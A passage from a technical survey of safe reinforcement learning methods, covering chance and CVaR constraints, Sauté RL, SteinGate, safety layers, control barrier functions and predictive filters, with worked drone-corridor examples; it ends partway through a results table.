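CSPO returns to the slow multiplier. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, start from the shortest step that would bring an unsafe policy back to the limit. If the violation is g and the cost gradient is ∇g, a linear approximation gives that step a length of g/‖∇g‖. Where the cost changes steeply, a short step is enough and a long one would overshoot. Where it is nearly flat, the policy has further to go. CSPO builds this into an effective multiplier,

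λ + α · max(0, g) / ‖∇g‖²,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation to remove at once. For a violation of 10 and α = 1, the extra term is 0.1 if the gradient has length 10, and 2.5 if it has length 2.

This extra term is a proportional controller like the one in PID control, except that the slope of the cost sets the gain and the term is zero whenever the policy is within its limit, so it leaves the stationary points of the original problem unchanged. The designer no longer has to guess K_P for every task, but the gain now depends on a noisy estimate of the gradient's length, so Belouadah and colleagues clip and smooth the weight. In their tests on navigation and locomotion tasks, CSPO returned to safety faster than other primal-dual and penalty methods while keeping most of its reward.

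A larger departure is cone-constrained policy learning. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, argue that expected cost is a poor training signal when violations are rare, and that it doesn't show whether the current state is heading for trouble. They replace it with a learned measure of future risk. Let s(x) be 0 in the safe set and rise towards 1 as the violation gets worse. The risk F of a state x satisfies

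F(x) = s(x) + γ(1 − s(x)) · E[F(next state)].

In the limiting case where s is either 0 or 1, a state from which the system first fails after N steps has a risk of γᴺ. With γ = 0.99, the risk is 0.90 for a failure 10 steps away and 0.37 for one 100 steps away, so the policy receives a risk signal long before the violation.

The policy update then has to combine a direction that raises the return with one that lowers the risk. Suppose these directions are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), which partly oppose each other. A Lagrangian update adds λ times the second to the first. At λ = 0.5 the sum slightly increases the risk, and at λ = 2 it lowers the return. Hao and colleagues instead remove from each direction the part that opposes the other, which leaves (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8). Every positive combination of these two vectors improves both return and risk. These combinations form the cone in the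 method's name, and the algorithm chooses one that balances return and risk. If the original directions are exactly opposite, removing the opposing parts leaves nothing, because no small step can improve both.

Under smoothness assumptions and a limit on the step size, each update made under conflict provably raises the return and lowers the risk, and the policy enters a low-risk region after a bounded number of updates and stays there. In an emergency-braking problem, the trained policy was safe from every tested state, and its performance was on average within 1.05 per cent of the best possible.

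The proof requires exact gradients, though, and training only estimates them. The paper also assumes deterministic dynamics, and its proof that zero risk means permanent safety covers only deterministic policies. In the corridor, the wind is Gaussian, so F is above zero at every position for every gain.

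## Safety as a limit on the probability of failure

Two very different policies can satisfy the same expected-cost constraint. For example, in episodes of 1,000 steps, a constraint might allow an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. One policy could make 25 unsafe steps in every episode, while another could be safe in 39 episodes out of 40 and unsafe at every step of the remaining one. Both average 25, so both satisfy the constraint.

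Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that expected-cost methods tolerate violations as long as the total stays low, whereas in autonomous driving even one collision is unacceptable. They instead use a chance constraint, which requires the whole episode to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, the erratic policy meets the limit because it fails in only 2.5 per cent of episodes, while the steady policy violates it by failing in all of them. This ranking makes sense if a single unsafe step destroys the robot. If an unsafe step only means driving slightly too fast, many engineers would prefer the steady policy.

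### The gradient of a chance constraint

Earlier work mostly replaced this probability with a bound or an approximation, because no one had written down a usable policy gradient for it. Chen and colleagues supplied one. Let G be 1 if every state in a trajectory is safe and 0 otherwise. The probability of a safe episode is the average of G, so G can take the place of the return in the derivation of the ordinary policy gradient:

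∇P(safe) = ∫ p(τ) ∇log p(τ) G(τ) dτ = E[ G · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

The dynamics drop out as before. Here G depends on the whole episode and multiplies every term, whereas in the gradient of the return, each action's term needs only the rewards that come after it.

The sampled gradient is therefore zero for every episode that contains an unsafe step, which is a serious problem early in training. In the corridor with a gain of 0.14, fewer than 0.1% of 1,000-step episodes are safe throughout, so a batch of 100 episodes usually contains no safe ones and its safety gradient is exactly zero. The update then follows the reward alone, and raising the Lagrange multiplier doesn't help because it multiplies zero.

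Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated agent that had to cross a square map with five round obstacles. With the weight on the safety gradient fixed at 6, the agent learned a safe route in 40,000 episodes. When they tried weights from 0.5 to 14, the hardest case took 2,000,000 episodes.

Failed episodes can contribute if we subtract a term from G. As with the return, this leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the term depends only on the history before the action. Mestres and colleagues include such a term in their general formula. One choice is to subtract 1 while the trajectory has been safe and 0 after it becomes unsafe. Safe episodes then contribute nothing, and in a failed episode every action before the first unsafe step gets a weight of −1. With a gain of 0.5, about one episode in ten fails, and this version removes the noise from the other nine.

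Such tricks help little when failure is almost certain, because the probability of failure then barely changes as the policy improves. A policy that cuts its unsafe steps from 500 to 100 per episode still fails almost every time, but its expected cost falls by 80 per cent. Expected cost therefore gives the more useful gradient at that stage.

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) adds a critic that estimates the probability of staying safe for the rest of the episode, given the current state and action. This estimate replaces G for every action up to the first unsafe step, so an episode that fails at step 400 contributes about 400 terms instead of none.

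On a similar map with a target of 95 per cent safe episodes, both versions approached the target within 250,000 episodes. The critic version approached it faster and varied less across five runs. Its critic was a function of the distance to the nearest obstacle and had only two learned parameters. A robot with dozens of state variables would need a much larger critic, which could add bias.

### Turning an expected-cost limit into a chance constraint

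The probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, by the union bound used earlier. Any algorithm for expected cost, including the Lagrangian method, can therefore enforce the chance constraint without the new gradient by keeping that expected number at or below δ. For δ = 0.05, the limit has to drop from 25 unsafe steps per episode to 0.05, or an average of one unsafe step in 20 episodes.

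A policy can keep its probability of failure within 5 per cent and still have an expected cost far above 0.05. If it fails in 5 per cent of its 1,000-step episodes and is unsafe at every step of those episodes, it averages 50 unsafe steps per episode, the most possible at that failure rate. An expected-cost limit of 50 is therefore necessary for the chance constraint but not sufficient, as *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* points out for the general case. A limit of 0.05, which is a thousand times stricter, is sufficient but not necessary.

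The conversion is more conservative when failures last longer. With a gain of 0.5, the drone in the corridor averages 0.107 unsafe steps per episode and fails in about 10 per cent of episodes, so the bound is nearly exact. The erratic policy's failures last 1,000 steps each. The policy already satisfies δ = 0.05, but to meet the converted limit it could fail only once in 20,000 episodes.

If the algorithm counts only the first unsafe step of each episode, the expected count equals the probability of failure. To do this, the algorithm only has to record whether the episode has already failed. The policy gradient of this expected count is the failure-only formula above with its sign reversed.

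Chen and colleagues bound how much return the ordinary conversion can lose. If the policy can represent any rule for choosing actions, the loss is at most λ*δT/(T+1), where T is the last time step and λ* is the best Lagrange multiplier for a constraint on the average share of safe steps. For long episodes with δ = 0.05 and λ* = 20, this bound is about 1 unit of return. But λ* depends on δ and can be large when safety is hard to achieve. In their navigation tests, policies trained on the probability itself earned more return at the same level of safety than policies trained on the average.

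Discounting makes the conversion stricter still. An unsafe step at time t adds only γᵗ to the discounted cost, so a late failure adds very little. Guaranteeing the chance constraint up to step T requires a limit of δγᵀ on the discounted cost. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.018 for T = 100 and about 0.000002 for T = 1,000. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) uses a discounted conversion for systems that run without restarts, and its guarantee also holds only up to a chosen T.

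### Conditional value at risk

A chance constraint does not account for how bad a failure is. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, by averaging the cost of the worst episodes, which at level α = 0.95 are the worst 5 per cent. The steady policy has a CVaR of 25. The erratic policy has a CVaR of 500, because half of its worst 5 per cent of episodes cost 1,000 and the other half cost nothing. A CVaR limit of 100 would therefore accept the steady policy and reject the erratic one, whereas the chance constraint does the opposite.

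For an episode with total cost C, CVaR has a form that suits gradient methods:

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / (1 − α) }.

The best ν is the cost at which the worst 5 per cent begins. When ν is fixed, the policy gradient has its usual form, except that the excess max(0, C − ν)/(1 − α) replaces the return. An algorithm can adjust ν along with the policy, raising it if more than 5 per cent of episodes exceed it and lowering it if fewer do. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) developed policy-gradient and actor-critic algorithms for both CVaR and chance constraints, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit.

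The main drawback is wasted data. The usual estimator, which *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes for returns, takes the threshold from the batch itself. At the 5 per cent level, the gradient from a batch of 100 episodes is therefore based on about five of them.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds that the gradient can vanish. This happens to the erratic policy at α = 0.99. The worst 1 per cent of its episodes all have a cost of exactly 1,000, so ν is 1,000, and the excess and the gradient are both zero, even though the policy fails disastrously.

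*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every trajectory but lowers any return above a cap to the cap. With the right cap, maximising the average capped return gives the same best policy as maximising the CVaR of the return. But the right cap is the tail threshold of that best policy, which the designer doesn't know before training.

### Sauté RL

The best policy for CVaR or a strict budget generally depends on the history of the episode as well as the current state. A robot that has used 24 of its 25 permitted unsafe steps should drive more carefully than one that has used none, but an ordinary policy gets no information about past unsafe steps.

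*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining safety budget z to the state. The budget starts at the limit d and falls by the safety cost of each step. With discounting, the remainder is also divided by the discount factor at every step. Once z is negative, the environment replaces the task cost with a large constant n at each step. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train in this modified environment without a Lagrange multiplier. The budget can also change after training. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 worked at budgets of 40 and 80 without retraining.

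In theory n is infinite. If the best policy then has a finite expected cost, it must stay within its budget with probability one, since any chance of exceeding it would make the expected cost infinite. In the corridor, every policy has an infinite expected cost because the Gaussian wind always has some chance of keeping the drone outside for more than 25 steps.

In practice n is finite, and very large values can make safety worse. On a simulated double pendulum with a budget of 40, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high safety costs. The number was higher again at 10,000 and 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

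An average can mislead even when the dynamics are deterministic. On the same task, CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO met the limit on average, but they favoured task performance from some starting positions and safety from others. The Sauté version of TRPO performed best overall. A policy trained without z in the state left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task.

On a single-pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues describe their Sauté RL policies as safe with probability one because no test episode exceeded the budget. They tested five training runs on 100 episodes each, and 500 episodes without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. On the harder Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes exceeded the budget, while CPO and the Lagrangian method violated it regularly. A CVaR constraint on the worst 1 per cent was a fairly good substitute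 there, but it failed on a robot-arm task. Sauté RL does nothing specific to prevent violations during training.

### SteinGate

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of all episodes with a distribution that the designer considers acceptable. The paper argues that fitting a model to only the few worst episodes is unstable, because the policy keeps changing and each batch contains few failures.

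1. Divide each episode's cost by the limit and cap the result at 1.
2. Compare the results with the reference distribution, which specifies an acceptable share of episodes at 0, an acceptable share at 1, and a smooth curve in between.
3. Add up the shortfall of episodes at 0, the excess at 1 and the mismatch in between to get a discrepancy D.
4. Compute U = R + λD, where R is the risk under the reference distribution. If U is within a set budget, take a step that raises the reward. Otherwise, take a step that lowers the cost and ignore the reward.

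If the reference allows 5 per cent of episodes to reach the limit and 15 per cent do, the excess adds 0.10 to D. A kernelised Stein discrepancy measures the mismatch in between, and requires only the sampled costs and the slope of the logarithm of the reference curve. If λ is large enough and D is exact, U is an upper bound on the policy's true risk. The switching resembles CRPO's, except that the test uses the distribution of costs instead of their average.

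The cap in step 1 makes a cost of 25 count the same as a cost of 1,000. With a limit of 25, every episode of the steady policy counts as a violation, but only one in 40 of the erratic policy's episodes does. The test therefore behaves more like a chance constraint than like CVaR, although Chemingui and colleagues call the method tail-sensitive.

The experiments used simulated robots, 10 million training steps, six random seeds and a limit of 25. The table gives the share of episodes within the limit over the last fifth of training and the average return of those episodes. The EVO method uses extreme value theory to model the worst costs.

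| Method | Point robot: within limit | Return | Car robot: within limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8% | 19.2 | 25.7% | 22.9 |
| Sauté | 56.3% | 14.3 | 57.5% | 17.5 |
| EVO | 98.8% | 3.7 | 99.7% | 3.2 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.8 | 99.8% | 12.7 |

On these goal-reaching tasks, SteinGate matched EVO's safety with about three to four times the return, but its return was about half of CPO's. On two tasks that reward driving in a circle, the gap in return between SteinGate and CPO was much smaller. With the point robot, SteinGate kept 99.2 per cent of episodes within the limit at a return of 46.2, while CPO kept 77.5 per cent within it at a return of 47.2. EVO's published code left several settings undocumented, so Chemingui and colleagues chose them themselves after a limited search.

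SteinGate also has a theorem that, under demanding conditions, each update keeps the risk within budget with high probability. The required λ has the discrepancy in its denominator, so it grows without limit as the policy approaches the reference. Its numerator, like CPO's bound, contains a maximum over all states, which cannot be measured from samples. The experiments use one set of parameters for all tasks instead of setting λ by the theorem.

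The code also replaces U with the sample average of the risk when a batch contains almost no violations and that average is below the reference level. The goal-reaching tasks used 16 episodes per update. A policy that violates the limit in 5 per cent of episodes has a 44 per cent chance of showing no violations in a batch of 16, so this check can easily miss a violation rate of that size.

### The case for keeping expected cost

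Defenders of expected cost can reply that measuring rare failures takes too much data. Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 to within 10 per cent of its value takes about 100,000 episodes, and each update changes the policy being measured. Mestres and colleagues give a formula for a number of episodes sufficient for their safety guarantee. To estimate the probability in a chance constraint to within 0.01, with a 1 per cent chance of a larger error, the formula gives about 120,000 episodes per update. Estimating the gradient takes more, roughly in proportion to the number of policy parameters. Wachi and colleagues find that most work on chance constraints relies on approximations or extra assumptions because the problem is hard to solve directly.

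An expected cost can also provide more information per episode, since it can count every unsafe step or even every near miss, while a failure indicator yields only one bit. A designer who is concerned that too many episodes will exceed the limit can lower it. The SteinGate experiments used a cost limit of 25 for every method, and a policy with an average cost of 25 will usually exceed 25 in many episodes. A fairer test would also have run CPO with lower limits.

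The dispute disappears in theory when the limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the probability of a positive cost is zero. Chen and colleagues likewise note that their chance-constrained and converted problems are equivalent at δ = 0. SB-TRPO, a trust-region method, sets the limit to zero.

A zero limit is hard to use when no policy can reach it. In the corridor, every gain has a positive expected cost, so with d = 0 the measured violation is never negative and an ordinary Lagrange multiplier can never fall. The multiplier rises after every failure, and training sacrifices more and more reward for an unreachable target. The designer therefore has to allow some positive expected cost, and by the union bound, a limit of δ expected unsafe steps per episode is a safe choice.

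## Safety by correcting each action

The methods described so far make safety part of the training objective, so the policy has to learn to be safe, often from its own failures. Control engineers tend to separate safety from learning. The policy outputs an action, and a safety filter checks whether that action could take the system out of the safe set. If it could, the filter replaces it with a nearby action that can't. The safety requirement applies in every state from the first training step, and the policy gradient optimizes only the reward.

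Unlike the policy gradient theorem, a filter requires knowledge of the dynamics, because it has to predict at least the next state. In the corridor the next position is x′ = x + u + w. Suppose the gust w never exceeds 0.1 in size. An action is then safe if the drone stays between the walls for every possible gust, which means

−0.9 − x ≤ u ≤ 0.9 − x.

At x = 0.8 the policy proposes u = 0.3, and the worst gust would take the drone to 1.2. The largest safe action is 0.1, so the filter applies that instead and the drone ends up between 0.8 and 1.0. Every position in the corridor has a safe action, so the filter makes the corridor invariant under any policy, even an untrained one that steers towards the walls. Exploration noise can't cause a failure either, because the filter acts after the noise is added.

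The guarantee holds only if the disturbance stays within the bound of 0.1. If the true disturbance reaches 0.2, the corrected action can take the drone to 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is outside the corridor. With the Gaussian wind used earlier, a gust towards the wall exceeds 0.1 in 16 per cent of steps, so a policy that always moves as far towards the wall as the filter allows would leave the corridor about once in six steps. The drone still never gets past 1.1 as long as the gusts stay within 0.2, because at 1.1 the filter requires u ≤ −0.2.

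### Safety layers

The engineer often can't write down how an action affects safety. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learned this from data. Their method watches a safety signal c(s), such as a temperature or the closeness to a wall, which must not exceed a limit C. It predicts the signal one step ahead with a model that is linear in the action:

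c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

A small neural network computes the vector g(s), which measures how strongly each component of the action moves the signal. The network learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions before the policy began training. The safety layer then solves

minimise ½‖a − μ(s)‖² subject to c(s) + g(s)ᵀa ≤ C,

where μ(s) is the action that the policy proposes. If μ(s) meets the constraint, it is the answer. Otherwise, the solution lies exactly on the limit. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives a = μ(s) − λg(s), and substituting this into c(s) + g(s)ᵀa = C gives

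λ = max(0, (g(s)ᵀμ(s) + c(s) − C) / (g(s)ᵀg(s))).

The maximum with zero covers both cases. In the corridor, g = 1, and a margin of 0.1 for the wind makes the limit C = 0.9. Then λ = 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.2, and the corrected action is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, as before. For two motors with g = (1, 2), c = 0.2, C = 0.6 and a proposed action of (0.3, 0.3), λ is 0.1 and the corrected action is (0.2, 0.1), so the second motor, which has twice the effect on the signal, gets twice the correction.

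The layer computes this multiplier afresh at every step, in about three lines of code, instead of learning it as the Lagrangian method does. With several constraints, the formula is exact only if at most one of them requires a correction at a time. Near a corner, correcting for one wall can leave the constraint for the other wall violated. Dalal and colleagues saw no trouble at corners in their tests, and suggest treating the distance to the nearest wall as a single signal when constraints overlap.

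The safety layer was tested on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. The learning algorithm was DDPG, a deep-network version of the deterministic policy gradient. With the layer, none of the ten runs per task, each with a different random seed, violated a constraint. Penalties for coming near a wall did not prevent violations at any margin tried. The layer also sped up learning. On the spaceship tasks, DDPG converged only with the layer, because without it crashes kept ending the episodes before the ship reached the target.

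The zero count depended on a safety margin as well as on the formula. For a = 0 the model predicts no change in the signal, so it fails to account for a spaceship coasting towards a wall with its engines off. Dalal and colleagues therefore started corrections 0.05 from the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide, and argue that such a margin is enough in systems where actions have short-term effects. They give no bound on the model's error. Training the model on episodes that each repeated a single random action improved its predictions but made the safety layer perform worse.

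### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function puts the requirement to stay inside a set into a form that a filter can check at every step. Let h(s) be a function that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. It is a discrete-time control barrier function if every safe state has an available action for which

h(s′) ≥ (1 − η) h(s), with η between 0 and 1.

If the filter always picks such an action, h loses at most a fraction η of its value per step. After t steps, h is at least (1 − η)ᵗ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative and the safe set is invariant.

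With a smaller η, the filter slows the drone down earlier. For the right-hand wall of the corridor, h(x) = 1 − x, which is 0.2 at x = 0.8. With η = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe, which gives the limit of 0.1 found above. With η = 0.5, h must be at least 0.1 at the next state for every gust, so the filter allows no action above 0.

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combined such a filter with a learned model. They write the dynamics as

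s′ = f(s) + g(s)a + d(s),

where f and g form a possibly crude model that the engineer supplies, and d is everything the model gets wrong. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a function together with its uncertainty, learns d from the measured prediction errors. Let m(s) be its estimate of d(s) and σ(s) the standard deviation. For a linear barrier function h(s) = pᵀs + q and a proposed action u, the filter finds the smallest correction a by solving a quadratic program:

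minimise ‖a‖ + Kε
subject to pᵀ[f(s) + g(s)(u + a) + m(s)] + q − k|p|ᵀσ(s) ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε,

along with the limits of the motors. The term k|p|ᵀσ(s) is a safety margin that shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose a steady draught pushes the drone 0.04 to the right at every step, and the data have located it to within 0.02. With η = 1 the filter then allows u up to 1 − 0.8 − 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.14, where the blanket bound of 0.1 allowed only 0.1.

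The slack ε keeps the program solvable when the motors are too weak to meet the condition. K is huge, for example 10¹², so the filter uses slack only when no action meets the condition without it. If the slack never exceeds some ε, the state stays in the larger set h(s) ≥ −ε/η. The same result holds when a disturbance exceeds its assumed bound by at most ε. With gusts of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the drone can reach 1.1 when η = 1 and 1.2 when η = 0.5. A small η makes the filter more cautious inside the corridor but allows a slower return from outside.

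Cheng and colleagues prove that the safe set is invariant with probability 1 − δ if the program is always solvable without slack. The proof requires the true d(s) to lie within k standard deviations of the estimate. They give k = 2 for 95 per cent confidence, but this applies to one state at a time. Keeping a system safe for a whole episode requires d(s) to lie within k standard deviations at every state the system visits, which generally takes a larger k.

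The experiments paired the filter with TRPO and DDPG. In one task, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the supplied model had the mass and length wrong by 40 per cent. In the other, the policy controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep it 2 metres from its neighbours, with a model that ignored drag. The filtered controllers never left the safe set in either task, while almost all unfiltered runs of the car task had collisions, even late in training. The filter kept the car safe even with DDPG, which never found a good policy for that task with or without it.

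### Lyapunov functions and a cost budget

The same kind of correction can enforce an expected-cost limit, if each step gets a share of the total. Chow, Nachum and colleagues, in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, do this with a Lyapunov function L, which here is a non-negative function that bounds future cost. It must satisfy

c(s) + γ E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s) at every state, and L(s₀) ≤ d,

where c is the safety cost and d the cost limit. We can read L as the remaining budget, which has to cover the present cost and the expected budget at the next state. Applying the inequality repeatedly from s₀ gives E[Σ γᵗc(sₜ)] ≤ L(s₀) ≤ d, which is the constraint of a CMDP.

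The algorithm builds L from the current policy, which must already meet the limit. It spreads the unused budget evenly over the steps, so each gets (1 − γ)(d − J_C), where J_C is the current policy's expected cost. With γ = 0.99, d = 25 and J_C = 15, this allowance is 0.1. In each state, the new action may raise the expected future cost by at most 0.1 over the old action. The discounted sum of 0.1 per step is 10, so a new policy that stays within the allowance in every state has a cost of at most 25. CPO's limit applies only to an average over the states that the old policy visited, which is why its worst-case bound needs such a large extra term.

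A continuous space has infinitely many states, and Chow and colleagues deal with the resulting constraints in two ways. Their θ-projection adjusts the policy's parameters and replaces the constraints with an average over sampled states. This gives up the advantage just described, and the update becomes the same as CPO's without the line search. Their a-projection instead adds a safety layer to the policy network. At each state it finds the action nearest to the proposal that satisfies

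(a − a_old)ᵀ g(s) ≤ allowance,

where a_old is the old policy's action and g(s) is the slope of the expected future cost with respect to the action, evaluated at a_old. With a slope of 2 and an allowance of 0.1, the action can move 0.05 in the costly direction. In many of the simulated locomotion tests, the a-projection converged faster and violated the constraint less than the θ-projection.

The main application was a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal it couldn't see, using a noisy laser scanner and no map. Chow and colleagues limited the total energy of collisions rather than setting a strict limit at every step, because a robot may brush against a wall but must not ram it. In simulation, the Lyapunov methods reached the goal within the collision limit more often than a Lagrangian method did. But every algorithm, including theirs, settled at an average total collision energy above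 the limit of 100, which they attribute to approximation errors, randomness and perhaps too strict a limit.

They then ran the a-projection policy on a real 150-kilogram Fetch robot in a working office. The robot drove about 500 metres over five repetitions of 12 tasks, through narrow corridors and around people, and avoided fixed and moving obstacles. Sometimes it stopped when it found no clear path. It also wobbled in a way that it hadn't in simulation, probably because the wheels slipped.

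The slope g(s) comes from a learned critic, so any error in the critic carries over to the filter, and the method has no provable safety guarantee. An earlier version of *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) used the word "guaranteeing" for near-constraint satisfaction at every update, but the published abstract uses "enforcing".

### Filters that plan ahead

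Checking only the next position is too late for a machine with inertia. Without wind, a drone with speed v follows x′ = x + v and v′ = v + u, where the motors can change the speed by at most 0.1 per step. At x = 0.5 and v = 0.2, the policy proposes u = 0.1. The next position is 0.7 for any action, so the check accepts the proposal. But the speed is then 0.3, and even with full braking the drone passes through 1.0 and 1.2 before stopping at 1.3.

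A predictive safety filter must find a complete plan before it accepts an action. It uses model predictive control, which optimises a sequence of future actions, applies only the first and repeats the calculation at the next step. Here the plan must keep the drone in the corridor and end in a terminal set, a set of states from which the drone can stay safe forever, such as those at rest between the walls. With u = 0, the drone can brake through 0.7 and 0.9 and stop at 1.0. Any larger u makes it overshoot, so the filter reduces u from 0.1 to 0.

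If the model is exact, a safe plan is always available, because after the first action the rest of the old plan still leads to the terminal set, where the drone can stay. The filter therefore needs only a small terminal set, and planning extends safety to every state from which the drone can reach that set within the planning horizon.

Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, object that the predictive filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger works independently of the policy, so the two may conflict and oscillate. They also object that its computationally demanding optimisation has to run in deployment as well as in training. Their own filter, which they call a safety guide, corrects the policy's whole Gaussian distribution, replacing it with the closest distribution, measured by KL divergence, whose actions lead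 to a safe plan with probability at least 1 − ε.

The training objective also subtracts a penalty for the distance between the proposed and corrected distributions. A policy that needs no correction avoids this penalty, so the objective favours policies whose proposals are already safe. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under this objective is safe without the guide, so the engineer can remove the guide after training. The proof covers only the optimal policy, which training may not reach.

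During training, the expected number of unsafe states in T steps is at most εT. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 1,000 in a million steps. After Pfrommer and colleagues slightly shrank the safe sets used in the optimisation, their simulated quadrotor entered no unsafe states in a million steps. Their method assumes known linear dynamics. The only randomness in its plan is the exploration noise in the first action, so it does not account for wind.

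### What a filter does to the policy gradient

A filter changes the distribution of executed actions. Suppose that at x = 0.8 in the corridor, the policy is Gaussian with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2. The filter lowers every proposed action above 0.1 to 0.1. Half of the executed actions therefore equal 0.1, and the Gaussian density no longer describes the distribution of executed actions.

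Using the executed action in the usual policy-gradient formula gives the wrong gradient. For a Gaussian policy with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2, the derivative of log π with respect to the mean is (u − 0.1)/0.2² at action u. Its average is zero over the proposed actions, as it should be, but −2 over the executed actions. Even if every action earned a reward of 1, the algorithm would keep lowering the mean.

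A simple remedy is to use the proposed action in the policy-gradient formula and treat the filter as part of the environment. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) proves that this gradient estimate is unbiased. The executed action is a fixed function of the proposed action and past states and actions, so the filter adds no term containing the policy parameters θ to the probability of a trajectory. The gradient can therefore be estimated without differentiating the filter.

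An unbiased gradient may still carry little information. If the policy's mean is 0.5, about 98 per cent of its proposals exceed 0.1, and all of these have the same result. Lowering the mean slightly would change the results very little, so the true gradient is close to zero and the policy keeps proposing actions that the filter has to correct. The same problem affects a learned critic, because its training data contain many different proposals with identical outcomes.

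Differentiating through the filter doesn't remove this problem. When a correction is active, the derivative of Dalal and colleagues' safety layer with respect to the proposal, with g held fixed, is

I − ggᵀ/(gᵀg).

This matrix removes the part of the gradient that points along g. A drone moving in two dimensions could still learn to move better along the wall, but it would get no signal about how hard to push towards the wall. In the one-dimensional corridor, the derivative is zero.

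Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, replace the filter with a policy that samples only safe actions. Let C(s) be the set of safe actions in state s. They cut off the policy's density outside C(s) and rescale the rest:

π_C(a|s) = π(a|s) / π(C(s)|s) for a in C(s), and 0 elsewhere.

The denominator is the probability that the original policy picks a safe action. It depends on θ, so the gradient gains a term:

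∇log π_C(a|s) = ∇log π(a|s) − ∇log π(C(s)|s).

With a mean of 0.1, the first term averages −4 over the safe actions and the second adds 4, so the bias disappears. The executed actions also spread over the safe range instead of piling up at its edge. For most policies, the algorithm has to estimate the denominator by sampling. To get a safe action, it can draw actions until one falls in C(s), but with a mean of 0.5 this takes 44 attempts on average.

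In their experiments, Suttle and colleagues avoided repeated draws by using a Beta distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1, and rescaling it to the safe range. When the action has several components, this range is the largest box that fits inside the safe set. They also proved that a policy-gradient algorithm with truncated policies converges to a stationary point, a result that may not hold with a projection filter.

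Suttle and colleagues compared the Beta policy with a filtered Gaussian policy on a simulated quadcopter, training both with PPO. Both stayed safe, and the filtered policy reached the goal when the obstacle was absent or far away. When the obstacle lay between the start and the goal, the filtered policy failed to reach the goal, while the Beta policy found a way around. They suspect that the filtered policy was learning to solve the problem without the obstacle and couldn't recover from the repeated corrections. The two policies also differed in the shape of their distributions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the filter.

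Cheng and colleagues had noticed the same mismatch between proposed and executed actions. They train another network to imitate the past corrections and add its output to the policy's proposal, so the next update starts from behaviour close to what the system actually did. A quadratic program still checks the final action, so errors in the imitation don't affect safety. In the pendulum task, the filter was inactive by the last iteration.

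### Smooth mixing and directional constraints

Two papers from 2026 try to keep hard safety while disturbing the learning less. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, start from a filter that switches to a backup controller when the state comes too close to the boundary. After the switch, the executed action doesn't depend on the learned policy at all, so the policy gets little information about how to avoid the next switch. Their method, AutoSafe, mixes the two actions instead:

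a = (1 − λ) a_policy + λ a_safe.

The weight λ rises smoothly from 0 deep inside the safe set to 1 at the boundary. If m is the safety margin, scaled to run from 1 down to 0, then

λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1).

Training adjusts the sharpness p along with the policy. Halfway to the boundary, λ is 0.38 for p = 1 and 0.08 for p = 5. The mixing multiplies both the exploration noise and the gradient that reaches the policy by 1 − λ. Exploration therefore decreases near the boundary, but the policy still receives a gradient until λ reaches 1.

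Mixing alone doesn't guarantee safety. At x = 0.8, for example, mixing a proposed action of 0.3 with a backup action of −0.4 gives 0.125 when the backup's weight λ is 0.25. This exceeds the limit of 0.1, which requires λ to be at least 0.29. AutoSafe's guarantee comes from the backup controller, which takes over completely when the margin runs out. In the experiments, the monitor checked only the state, so the switch had to happen while the backup controller could still recover.

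Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with other methods on four simulated tasks, with five seeds each. The table gives average returns and violation counts for the two harder tasks. SAC (soft actor-critic) is the learning algorithm without any safety mechanism, and Simplex is the filter with abrupt switching.

| Method | Quadrotor: return | Violations | Four-legged robot: return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
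| SAC | 0.6 | 2,437 | 602 | 1,896 |
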